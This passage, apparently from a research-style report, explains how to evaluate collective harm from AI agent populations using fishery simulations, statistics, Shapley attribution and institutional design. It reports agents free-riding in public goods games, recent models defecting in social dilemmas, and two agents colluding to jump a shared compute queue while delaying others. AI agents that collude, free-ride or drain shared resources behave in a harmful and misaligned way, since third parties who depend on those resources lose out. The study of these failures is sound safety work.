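Neither experiment contains anything a group could damage. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" for a gap between individual preferences and the group's choice, and they note that it doesn't directly correspond to a conflict with human values. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) quotes De Marzo describing the other setup as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". Dolan also reports follow-up work, not yet peer-reviewed, in which models that answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers after learning that a group had answered wrongly. This is closer to harm, but still far from depleting a resource.

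Agreement can be good or bad for a shared resource. Five fishing agents that agree on 10 tons each preserve the stock, while 100 assistants that agree to call the timetable service at 3 a.m. create a queue. Treating 30 or 1,000 agents as a safety limit would be a mistake in either case. Willis and colleagues' games are more relevant because the players' choices affected one another's payoffs. In those games, large groups ended up much less cooperative than small ones.

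Group size had opposite effects in the two experiments. Larger groups became more certain to settle on a particular word in the naming game, but less able to settle on any choice when each agent read a list of everyone's choices. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a larger group will be more orderly or more chaotic.

### Sizes beyond the budget

The simplest approach is to test a series of group sizes, such as 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 agents, scaling the resource by the same rule at each step. The evaluator uses the smaller groups to predict the result at 80 and records the prediction before running the largest group. If the prediction fails, there is no basis for extrapolating to 1,000. If it succeeds, extrapolation is more plausible, but a threshold could still lie above 80. Computation can also grow faster than the number of agents. When every agent reads a list of all the others' choices,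 doubling the group quadruples the text the models must process in each round.

Replacing the agents with stand-ins that need less computation allows much larger groups. In the naming game, an agent that remembers five encounters can be in only 1,365 memory states. Flint and colleagues recorded each model's word probabilities in every state, then ran simulated agents that chose words using those probabilities. Stand-ins need to be checked against the real models in groups small enough to run both. The researchers did this and found close agreement. The method depends on having few states. A fishing agent that reads its neighbours' messages could face too many different situations to record its responses to each.

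Programs that a model writes in advance, like those of Willis and colleagues, can handle situations nobody has listed. The evaluator should check that a program takes about as much from the stock as the model does when it decides month by month, especially when the stock is low.

A fitted model replaces each agent with a short formula. Itkin did this for EconAgent, a simulated economy in which language models act as households and decide whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin estimated the formula's 12 parameters from a few thousand decisions by DeepSeek, at a cost of about a dollar or less per experiment.

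Whether such a formula can be simplified to one average agent depends on what information the agents receive. If they all react to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, their random differences cancel and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If communities receive different information, everyone in a community makes the same mistake, so the error falls only as the number of communities rises, not as each community gains members.

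Sharp changes in behaviour cause another error that larger groups don't remove. Suppose a fishing agent takes 10 tons if it believes the lake holds at least 50 tons, and otherwise takes nothing. The lake holds 60 tons, but half the agents estimate 75 and half estimate 45. A model of one average agent, which estimates 60, predicts a catch of 10 tons per agent, but the actual average is 5.

If m₁ is this fixed error and v₁ is the variance of the random error for one agent, the random part for N agents is √(v₁/N). The two parts are equal at

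N* = v₁ / m₁²

Beyond N*, a larger group hardly improves the average-agent model. Itkin estimated N* at about 25,000 for the spending decision but only 29 for the work decision, where the error stayed flat from 100 to 3,200 agents, as that estimate implies. Of the five predictions Itkin registered in advance for each decision, all held for spending and two failed for work. Itkin proposed the N* explanation only after seeing these results. The tests compared the average-agent model with populations of fitted agents, so they are weak evidence that fitted agents behave like real language models in large groups.

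The evaluator has to check a fitted model against an outcome that was not used to fit it and that depends on the agents' behaviour. EconAgent reproduces a known relation between unemployment and output, with a correlation of −0.918. Itkin showed that simulated households that decide whether to work by tossing a coin produce −0.998, so matching that relation is not evidence about how the agents behave. The evaluator also has to refit the formula when the prompt changes. When Itkin asked the same language model to reason before deciding, the correlation between unemployment and inflation went from −0.43 to −0.73.

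### Why the run is the unit

Each setting of the energy-reserve study has ten runs of four agents over 24 rounds. That produces 960 agent-rounds but only ten independent observations, one per run. The four agents in a run draw on the same reserve, so if one request drains it early, all four are worse off in every later round.

The *within-run correlation*, ρ, measures how much agents in the same run resemble one another. It is 0 if their returns are no more alike than those of agents from different runs, and 1 if all the agents in a run get the same return. With k agents in each run, the number of independent returns that would carry the same information about the average is

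effective number = (runs × k) / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Ten runs of four agents give 40 returns. If ρ is 0.9, the effective number is 40 / 3.7, or about 10.8. Treating the 40 returns as independent would make the reported margin of error about half as wide as it should be. Enlarging each group to 100 agents would raise the effective number only to 11.1, but doubling the number of runs would raise it to 21.6.

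The evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by calculating one figure for each run, such as the group's total catch, and analysing those figures. This also works for comparisons within a run. To test whether focal agents earn more than background agents, the evaluator calculates the difference between their average earnings in each run and analyses those differences.

Repeated runs are independent only if something random differs between them. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and every run starts identically, ten runs provide no more information than one. Ten independent runs under one prompt support a claim only about that prompt. To make a claim about how owners' instructions generally affect the fishery, the evaluator needs to test many different instructions and treat each instruction, rather than each run, as the unit of analysis.

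### Collapses that have not happened yet

Suppose none of ten fishery runs collapses. If the true collapse rate is q, the probability of seeing no collapse in n runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result, in the sense of a one-sided 95 per cent bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, none of which collapsed | Highest compatible collapse rate |
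|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The reproduction of GovSim used three runs per model. GPT-4o had no collapses in its three runs, which at 95 per cent confidence is compatible with a collapse rate of up to 63 per cent. The five runs without a collapse in the original fishery are compatible with a rate of up to 45 per cent. Even 100 runs without a collapse would be compatible with up to about 30 collapses among 1,000 deployed fisheries.

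When runs are expensive, the evaluator can estimate the rate of a rare collapse in stages. Suppose the stock falls below 50 tons in 10 of 100 runs. The evaluator saves the state of each of those 10 runs at that point and continues it ten times with new random choices. If 20 of the 100 continuations end in collapse, the estimated rate is 20 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2 per cent. Continuations from the same saved state resemble one another, so they don't count as 100 independent runs. The method also doesn't help when a group empties a full lake in a single month, because there is no intermediate state to save.

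### Averages over split results

At a group size of ten, 72 per cent of the GPT-4o groups that reached consensus in the naming game chose "African". Almost all agents within each of these groups used the same word, but averaging word use across the groups would suggest a population divided 72 to 28.

Average welfare can mislead in the same way. Suppose population A lands 600 tons in each of eight runs and collapses after landing 160 tons in each of the other two. Population B lands 500 tons in every run.

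| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total catch | 512 | 500 |
| Median total catch | 600 | 500 |
| Runs that collapsed | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean of the two worst runs | 160 | 500 |

A looks better by both the mean and the median, although no run of A landed close to 512 tons. The evaluator should plot every run as a separate point, give the collapse rate with its margin of error, and report the average of the worst runs, perhaps the worst two of ten or the worst ten of 200. Choosing that number in advance prevents anyone from picking the cut-off that makes a product look best.

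Averaging the stock across runs before calculating the shortfall can hide the runs that fell short. If half the groups leave 80 tons after their catch and half leave 20, the average stock is 50 tons, which gives a shortfall of 0. Calculating the shortfall for each run and then averaging gives 0.3. It also helps to plot the stock over time separately for each run, because an average of sudden collapses in different months can look like a slow decline.

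### Comparing populations

A *permutation test* suits small numbers of runs with such uneven results, because it doesn't assume that the results follow a bell curve. The evaluator pools the runs from both populations, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and records the difference between the groups. The *p-value* is the share of all possible splits that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that chance would rarely produce a difference this large if the populations behaved alike.

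The test has to shuffle whole runs, because shuffling agents separately would treat four agents on the same reserve as independent and could make a chance difference look convincing.

In the comparison of A and B, both collapses occurred in A. If the populations were equally prone to collapse, two collapses would both fall in A by chance 24 per cent of the time, so ten runs each are too few to show that A is more dangerous. The difference is much clearer in the energy reserve, where each model's ten runs at a demand ratio of 1.1 all had larger shortfalls than any of its ten at 1.0. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 runs into two groups of ten, and only two separate the results that completely, so the p-value for each model is about 0.00001.

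With three runs per population, a permutation test has only 20 ways to divide the six runs between the two populations. Even if every run of one population scores higher than every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so no result can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

Testing many things produces false alarms. Suppose an evaluator compares two models on five measures, at four group sizes and under three prompts, which makes 60 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, about three will look significant even if the models are identical. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here to 0.00083, and keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 per cent. A permutation test can reach that threshold only with at least seven runs per model in each condition, even if the two models' results don't overlap at all.

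*Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. An evaluator screening many prompts for problems might instead use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which finds more of the real problems but allows some false alarms, limiting their expected share among the differences it reports.

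It is often better to choose one main comparison before the first run, such as the collapse rate at the largest feasible group size, and treat the others as exploratory. If one prompt leads to three collapses in ten runs but the difference is no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, the collapses are still a warning, and the sensible response is to run that prompt another hundred times.

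## Tracing collective harm to agents, instructions or rules

Once repeated runs confirm that a population ruins its fishery, somebody has to decide what to change. An evaluator can look for the cause by altering one thing, running the population again and comparing the results. With five greedy agents, there are four obvious things to alter:

| Change | What stays the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
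| One agent takes 10 tons instead of 12 | The other agents, the instructions, the rules | The fish still run out in month 3 |
| All five owners switch to a model that takes 10 | The instructions, the rules | The fishery survives |
| The owners ask for restraint | The model, the rules | Depends on how the model responds |
| Nobody may land more than 10 tons a month | The model, the instructions | The fishery survives |

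Suppose AI agents overfish a shared fishery, and either replacing their model or adding a catch limit would prevent it. An evaluator who tests only one of these fixes will probably blame whatever that fix changed, either the model or the rules.

### Replacing one agent at a time

Replacing one greedy agent with a restrained one cuts the monthly requests from 60 tons to 58. The stock falls from 100 tons at the start of month 1 to 84 in month 2 and 52 in month 3, when the agents take all of it. This happens whichever agent the evaluator replaces, so by this test no single agent is responsible for the collapse.

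When only one of the five agents takes 12 tons and the others take 10, the fish run out in month 5. Replacing the agent that takes 12 prevents the collapse, so by the same test that agent alone is now the cause. It takes 12 tons in both populations, and counts as the cause in the second only because the others take less there.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a version of this test, the *difference reward*, to train agents that work in groups:

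Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

G is the result for the whole group, z is what all the agents do, and the second term is the result if agent i does some default action cᵢ while the others do the same as before. The second term doesn't depend on agent i's own choice, so anything the agent does to raise D raises G by the same amount. That makes D a good training signal. Using it to assign blame is harder, because the answer depends on the default:

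| Population | Agent assessed | Group's catch in a year | D if the default is 10 tons | D if the default is not fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five take 12 | Any | 160 | −8 | −416 |
| One takes 12, four take 10 | The one that takes 12 | 248 | −352 | −232 |
| One takes 12, four take 10 | Any that takes 10 | 248 | 0 | −256 |
| Five take 10 | Any | 600 | 0 | +120 |

If the default is to catch nothing, all five greedy agents receive heavy blame under the test, because any four of them request only 48 tons and the stock refills. In the mixed population, the restrained agents even rate slightly worse than the one that overfishes. Removing any agent saves the fish, but the group loses less catch when the agent removed is a restrained one, which takes only 10 tons. The default therefore has to represent what each agent was entitled to take, which is a judgement about fairness that the evaluator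 should state.

The evaluator also has to decide whether the other agents can react when one agent is replaced. In the earlier example, the bully takes 30 tons a month while its four neighbours cut their catch to 5 each. If the evaluator replaces the bully with an agent that takes 10 and keeps the neighbours' catches as recorded, the yearly total falls from 600 tons to 360, so the bully appears to add 240. If the neighbours can react, they go back to 10 tons each, the total stays at 600, and the bully adds nothing. With language models, letting the neighbours react means rerunning the whole simulation for each replacement.

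### Dividing a collapse among the agents

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, handles cases in which several agents would each have been enough to cause the harm. Let v(S) be the harm when the agents in the set S behave as they really did and everyone else follows the default. With n agents, agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

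where the sum covers every set S that leaves out agent i. In practice, one can imagine lining up the agents in random order, switching them one by one from the default to their real behaviour, and recording how much harm each switch adds. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders.

For the five greedy agents, let the default be 10 tons, and let v be 1 if the fish run out within 12 months and 0 otherwise. The first agent to switch to 12 tons always raises v from 0 to 1, and the other four switches don't change it. Each agent comes first in a fifth of the orders, so each gets a share of one fifth.

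Agents that behave differently can get different shares, depending on how the evaluator measures the harm. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons, another takes 12 and three take 10. Either of the first two would empty the fishery alone, so each gets half of the collapse. Now measure the harm as catch lost compared with the restrained group's 600 tons. The agent that takes 20 would cost the group 440 tons by itself, the agent that takes 12 would cost 352, and together they cost 448. Their shares are

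agent that takes 20: ½ × [440 + (448 − 352)] = 268 tons

agent that takes 12: ½ × [352 + (448 − 440)] = 180 tons

The shares always add up to the total harm, unlike difference rewards. In the group of five greedy agents, each agent's share of the lost catch is 88 tons, for a total of 440, while the five difference rewards with the same default add up to −40.

A share of one fifth does not establish who is responsible, because the formula leaves out what each owner knew, whether an agent had a reasonable alternative and who wrote its instructions. The share also depends on who counts as a participant. Suppose one developer supplied three of the five greedy agents and another supplied two. If the participants are the agents, the developers' shares of the collapse are three fifths and two fifths, but if the participants are the developers, each has half, because either one's agents would have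 ruined the fishery without the other's.

The shares are also a poor guide to remedies. Correcting one agent has no effect on the risk of collapse unless the other four also change, so it doesn't reduce that risk by a fifth. An evaluator who wants to recommend a remedy has to test it.

Computing the exact value requires testing every possible set of agents. Five agents have 32 sets and 20 agents have about a million, and each set may need several runs. If many agents are identical, only the number of each kind matters, so five identical agents require six populations instead of 32. Otherwise, the evaluator can estimate the value by adding agents in randomly sampled orders. With 100 agents, 1,000 orders would take up to 100,000 simulations. An agent whose true share of a collapse is 1 per cent would then get an estimate between about 0.4 and 1.6 per cent, even if the simulation involves no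 chance.

### Measures from banking

Financial economists also try to work out how much one institution endangers a whole system, usually without being able to run experiments. They start from *value at risk*, the loss that a bank exceeds only in, say, 5 per cent of periods. Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed *CoVaR*, which is the value at risk of the whole financial system when a particular bank is in a stated condition. A bank's contribution is the difference between two such conditions:

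ΔCoVaRᵢ = CoVaR(system | bank i in distress) − CoVaR(system | bank i in its normal state)

An evaluator could adapt Adrian and Brunnermeier's ΔCoVaR to the fishery by comparing runs in which one agent requests unusually large amounts with runs in which its requests are normal. If the group's loss exceeds 440 tons in 5 per cent of the first set and 100 tons in 5 per cent of the second, the agent's ΔCoVaR is the difference, 340 tons. But if all five agents rely on the same faulty estimate of the stock, they will overfish in the same runs and each will have a ΔCoVaR of 340 tons. The five figures add up to 1,700 tons, although even the restrained group lands only 600 tons in a year. Adrian and Brunnermeier caution that their measure doesn't distinguish a bank's causal effect from its exposure to a common shock.

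*Marginal expected shortfall*, which Viral Acharya and colleagues proposed, reverses the comparison by measuring each bank's average loss when the system does worst. These losses do add up to the system's loss, but the measure can attribute the harm to its victims. When one agent takes 20 tons a month and four take 10, the large taker ends the year 66.7 tons short of the 120 it could have had, and each of the others ends 93.3 tons short. The measure would assign most of the loss to the four agents that took less.

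Such measures can help an evaluator decide which agents to investigate when nobody can replace them and rerun the system. Replacing agents in a simulation gives better evidence of cause.

### Are the models to blame?

Researchers disagree about whether collective failures come mainly from the models or from missing *institutions*, meaning rules about who may use a resource, what happens to those who take too much and how a group makes decisions.

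*Corrupted by Reasoning* is the best-known evidence that collective harm can come from the models themselves. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, agents first chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then could each contribute up to 20 tokens to a pool that grew by a factor of 1.6. In the group with sanctions, a token spent on punishment took three tokens from another member, and a token spent on reward gave another member one. An agent counted as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

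| Model | Free-riding | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 14.9 | 58.9% |
| o1-mini | 69.3% | 5.4 | 28.0% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 51.4% | 9.2 | 47.6% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 7.2% | 9.3 | 42.9% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 0% | 11.1 | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 29.5% | 12.6 | 70.5% |

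Every agent faced the same options, so the differences between rows must come from the models or from chance. They are too large to ignore, particularly for o1-mini, which had five runs. Reasoning may not be the cause, because o1-mini and Llama differ in many other ways. The three settings of o3-mini allow a cleaner comparison because only the amount of reasoning varies. Across them, free-riding falls from 7 per cent to zero and then rises to 30 per cent in a single run.

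The agents chose their own groups, which further complicates the comparison. The o1-mini agents played mostly without sanctions, so their low contributions may partly reflect the rules they chose. But GPT-4o-mini avoided sanctions in about two fifths of cases and never free-rode, so the lack of sanctions can't be the whole explanation. Assigning each model's agents to groups instead of letting them choose would separate the effect of the model from that of the rules.

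These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer results show a less clear difference between reasoning models and others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, each played once. The recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games but free-rode in about 80 per cent of cases in the public goods game, whereas it never free-rode in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* played repeatedly, could punish one another and received no explicit goal, while those in *CoopEval* were told to maximise their own points, so a model's rate of free-riding can't be treated as a fixed trait.

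### Or are the rules missing?

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that individually aligned agents can still produce unsafe outcomes together when they share finite resources such as computing power or a public database. Guzman Piedrahita also led the free-rider study, so the two positions don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

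Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. An agent that follows its owner's request for a large catch is aligned with its owner. If alignment also requires leaving enough fish for everyone else, the greedy agents are misaligned and the collapse is a fault in the model. But even an agent that tries to leave enough needs information about how much the others will take, and a rule can provide it.

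More direct evidence comes from Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They built 15 scenarios and varied features of the interaction, such as who could talk to whom, while keeping the agents' roles, prompts and objectives fixed. In one scenario, agents compete for cheap computing time and can pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Two agents sometimes helped each other move up the queue while repeatedly delaying the others. Prompt warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed to stop such behaviour when it still benefited the agents and nothing in the environment prevented it.

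The conference abstract *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that safety design should focus on mechanisms rather than agents. The failed warnings are not enough to support this conclusion, because a sentence in a prompt is a weak safeguard and a model with different training might have behaved differently in the same queue.

### Changing the rules around the same models

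CoopEval is a stronger test of institutions because the same six models play the same games under different mechanisms. Under *repetition*, partners meet again and remember recent rounds. Under *reputation*, partners change, but each player sees how the new partner has behaved. Under *mediation*, players may let a third party decide for them, following a plan everyone knows. Under *contracts*, players agree on payments that depend on what each does. The scores below are scaled so that universal defection is 0 and universal cooperation is 1.

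| Mechanism | Average payoff | After the population shifts to models that earn more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With the models unchanged, contracts raise the payoff from 7 per cent to 80 per cent of the way to full cooperation. Copying successful agents worsened outcomes in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated. The last column shows that it also does so here without a mechanism, but that with a good mechanism it favours models that cooperate.

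Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism, but universal defection remains one too, so the mechanisms don't guarantee cooperation. The agents also wrote and voted on the contracts and the mediators' plans, so the quality of the institution depended partly on the models. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen. Each combination of models, game and mechanism had only three runs, so the averages are much more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

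Leadership experiments show how easily a change in institutions can also bring a change in agents' dispositions. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adapts GovSim's fishery so that candidates propose policies each cycle and the other agents elect one candidate. The winner guides the discussion, but every agent still decides its own catch. Across three models, groups with elections caught 55.4 per cent more fish than groups without a leader and lasted 128.6 per cent longer.

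However, the researchers prompted the candidates to have personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive, while all agents in the groups without leaders were neutral. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful, the average catch was 118 without a leader and 179 with elections. Under a permanent leader, it was 221 if the leader was prosocial and 101 if competitive. The leader's personality made a bigger difference than having elections. Voters tended to choose prosocial and altruistic candidates, though, which is an advantage of elections when nobody knows in advance which leader is good. To isolate that advantage, the researchers could have added groups with the same four personalities but no leader and no vote.

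In Rehm's version of the fishery, agents could propose laws as short computer programs, test them and vote on them, and the simulation enforced those that passed. When the lake could feed everyone, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without starvation rose from 52.5 per cent to 75 per cent. The p-value was 0.035, or 0.211 after correcting for the study's six comparisons, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

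When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed five agents, self-government raised the share of successful runs only from zero to 2.5 per cent. Two further changes, letting the agents reason at greater length and giving the group a treasury of 100 units, each raised it to 27.5 per cent. But all 11 successes with extra reasoning involved removing members from the group, while ten of the 11 with a treasury kept all five. The success rate was therefore the same whether the change was to how the agents think or to what the group owns, and only the number of survivors showed which remedy most people would prefer.

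### Crossing models with rules

A *factorial design* tests every model under every rule. In the smallest version for the fishery, two models meet two rules, and the table gives the group's yearly catch:

| | Open access | Limit of 10 tons per agent each month |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents that request 10 | 600 | 600 |
| Five agents that request 12 | 160 | 600 |

A researcher who studies only open access finds that the greedy model costs 440 tons. One who studies only the greedy model finds that the missing limit costs 440 tons. Both are right, and adding their figures would count the loss twice. The *interaction* measures how much the effect of the rule depends on the model:

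interaction = (600 − 160) − (600 − 600) = 440

Here the interaction equals the whole loss, because the harm occurs only when a greedy model is combined with open access. If the evaluator treats the model and the rule as two participants, the Shapley value assigns 220 tons of the loss to each. If the greedy model had landed 160 tons under both rules, the model alone would account for the whole loss.

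Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, ran a much larger experiment of this kind, with 33,924 games across seven models, five rules and 228 starting conditions. Three agents with unequal resources had to raise a set amount between them. If they fell short, the rule determined who was eliminated: the poorest agent, the richest, one chosen by vote, one chosen at random, or nobody until the final round, when all three were eliminated. In the published averages, changing only the rule moved the share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model, and changing only the model moved it by 31 to 68 points, depending on the rule.

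Those 35 averages allow a rough division of the variation. The model accounts for about 38 per cent, the rule for about 27 per cent, and the combination of the two for the remaining third. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a safety test of either the rule or the model alone would not have predicted how safe they were in combination. The percentages also depend on which models and rules Chen included. Adding a few disastrous rules, for example, would increase the share attributed to rules. The agents couldn't communicate, and no rule in the experiment resembled a catch limit, so these percentages may not apply to a fishery.

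Instructions belong in the design as a third factor, alongside models and rules. Three models, three instructions and four rules make 36 combinations. Running each combination ten times takes 360 simulations, and doing so at two levels of scarcity takes 720. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) likewise proposes running matched populations of agents under alternative institutions. Matched populations start with the same stock, information and number of agents, so these can't explain a difference in outcomes between rules.

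Even in a full factorial design, the effect of a rule is hard to separate from the effect of telling agents about it, because a new rule changes both what agents can do and what their prompt contains. Chen tested this with GPT-5.1 by removing the sentence saying that the game would eliminate the poorest agent, while the game went on doing so. In one-round games, the share in which a poorest agent was eliminated fell from 81 per cent to 22. In three-round games it fell only from 87 per cent to 65, as agents worked out the rule from what happened. Rehm similarly found that agents approved a law removing a member in 8 per cent of votes when the ballot named the victim, and in 55 per cent when the removal would come later and the ballot showed no victim.

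For the fishery, the evaluator can separate the effect of announcing a catch limit from the effect of enforcing it by running the simulation with a limit that is both announced in the prompt and enforced, only announced, only enforced, or absent. If announcing the limit is enough to save the fish, the agents may have treated it as advice, and another model might ignore it. If the fish survive only when the limit is enforced, the owners need someone with the authority to enforce it.

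## Checking results against deployed agents

Once agents are in use, nobody can rerun the fishery with one of them replaced. Developers usually measure a new product with an *A/B test*, in which they give it to a randomly chosen half of their users and compare the two halves. This works for a spelling checker, because one person's corrections don't affect anyone else's, but it gives misleading results when users compete for the same thing.

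### When both halves share a resource

Suppose 100 people each want one of a clinic's 50 appointments, and a developer runs an A/B test by giving booking agents to half of them. Of the 50 people with agents, 35 get an appointment (70 per cent), compared with 15 of the 50 without (30 per cent), so the test shows a gain of 40 percentage points. But the clinic still has only 50 appointments, so if everyone has an agent, the success rate is 50 per cent, the same as when nobody had one.

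Half of the apparent 40-point gain comes from the other group's loss. Compared with a world without agents, ten appointments moved from people without agents to people with them, raising the rate for people with agents by 20 points and lowering it for the others by 20. Statisticians call it *interference* when giving the product to one person changes the result for another. A larger test wouldn't remove the interference, since 10,000 people competing for 5,000 appointments would produce the same 40-point gap.

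To decide whether to give the agents to everybody, the developer needs a different figure:

total effect = average result if everyone has an agent − average result if nobody has one

Here universal adoption brings no total benefit, so if each agent costs $5 a month, the 100 people are together $500 a month worse off. Yet anyone who gave up their agent alone would lose out to the rest, which makes this a social dilemma. Interference can also hide a benefit. If the agents promptly cancel appointments that their users no longer need, people without agents gain too, and comparing the half with agents to the half without misses that shared gain.

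### Randomising whole groups

*Cluster randomisation* avoids the problem by assigning the product to everyone who shares a resource, or to none of them. If 20 towns each have their own clinic, the evaluator gives agents to every patient in ten randomly chosen towns and to none in the other ten. Both sets of towns have a success rate of 50 per cent, so the evaluator correctly finds no effect.

The sample is much smaller because the town is now the unit of analysis. For example, 2,000 patients in 20 towns provide only 20 results. With eight towns, four of them with agents, a two-sided permutation test can't produce a p-value below 2/70, or about 0.03, however large the difference. The towns also have to be separate, because if the agents can book appointments in the next town, they take them from the comparison group and reintroduce the original error.

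To find the adoption rate at which problems begin, the evaluator can vary the rate across clusters and randomly choose which users in each cluster get the product. Comparing only full adoption with none would not identify that rate. Suppose 25 towns each run a copy of the timetable service with 12,000 credits a day. Each town has 100 users with assistants and 200 people without assistants who together need 2,000 requests a day. The evaluator assigns five towns to each of the five adoption rates below. Users chosen to get the product have the eager assistant, which makes 115 requests a day for each user. The other users keep the sparing assistant, which makes 80.

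| Users with an eager assistant | Credits that assistants use | Credits left for other people | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| 25 | 8,875 | 3,125 | 0 |
| 50 | 9,750 | 2,250 | 0 |
| 75 | 10,625 | 1,375 | 625 |
| 100 | 11,500 | 500 | 1,500 |

Refusals begin when 58 of the 100 users have an eager assistant, so a trial that stopped at half adoption would show no harm to anyone. From then on, each further user who switches makes other people lose 35 requests a day. A developer who extrapolates linearly from a small pilot to the whole market will miss such a threshold.

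Some resources have no separate copies, such as a timetable service that the whole country uses. The evaluator can then turn the eager setting on for everyone on randomly chosen days and off on the rest, and compare the two sets of days. This design, called a *switchback*, suits the timetable service because its credits refill every midnight, so Monday's requests can't cause refusals on Tuesday.

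The same design would fail badly in the fishery. Suppose the five agents are greedy in month 1, restrained in month 2 and greedy again in month 3. In month 1 they land 60 tons and leave 40, which grow to 80. In month 2 they land 50 and leave 30, which grow to 60. In month 3 they land all 60. The greedy months average 60 tons and the restrained month 50, so the comparison favours greed, even though the fishery is now empty. The comparison is unfair because the restrained month started with a stock that the first greedy month had reduced. To correct this, the evaluator would have to close the fishery after each greedy month until the stock was full again.

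### Crawlers and overloaded websites

None of the field evidence below comes from these kinds of trials, so each case needs a separate judgement about what would have happened without the agents.

The web crawlers that Willis and colleagues mention did the clearest harm to outsiders. Several companies' crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites, and their combined traffic resembled a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with requests until it fails. Some sites went down. Willis and colleagues describe the effect as accidental. A crawler that fetched every page it was set to fetch would have a perfect individual score, even though the people who kept their code on the site could not reach it.

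This case shows that automated systems have damaged a shared resource in the real world, but not how often. It is also weak evidence of what a language-model agent would do if it noticed the site slowing down, because a crawler follows much simpler rules. The operator of a struggling site could measure the damage with a switchback experiment, blocking known crawlers on randomly chosen days and comparing human visitors' wait times with those on other days. This works only if crawlers identify themselves honestly.

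### Code review as a shared limit

The best-documented case concerns code reviewers' attention. To change a company's software, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. Every programmer relies on the same colleagues' time for these reviews.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not change.

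Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The part due to AI is less certain. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The change in who checked the code was much starker:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
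| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. By rough arithmetic, human reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before. The share that no human reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of such pull requests rose about ninefold.

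These figures are good evidence that a shared limit came under strain while individual output rose. The company's target was a count of merged pull requests, so it measured only the rise in output. Reviewers also seem to have skimmed, as the overstretched volunteers in the free-software example might. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

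There is no evidence that the software itself got worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss outages, undiscovered faults and code that is hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people no longer looked for. The planted-fault test suggested for those volunteers would help settle this.

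The estimate of individual gains may be too high, because the developers with and without AI shared reviewers. If the AI users' extra pull requests delayed colleagues who did not use AI, or took up their time with reviewing, the comparison counted some of the colleagues' loss as a gain for the users, as it did at the clinic. The researchers counted pull requests written, not those merged, which should limit this error. The review figures have no comparison group, since they describe one company at two points in time, and the company was growing.

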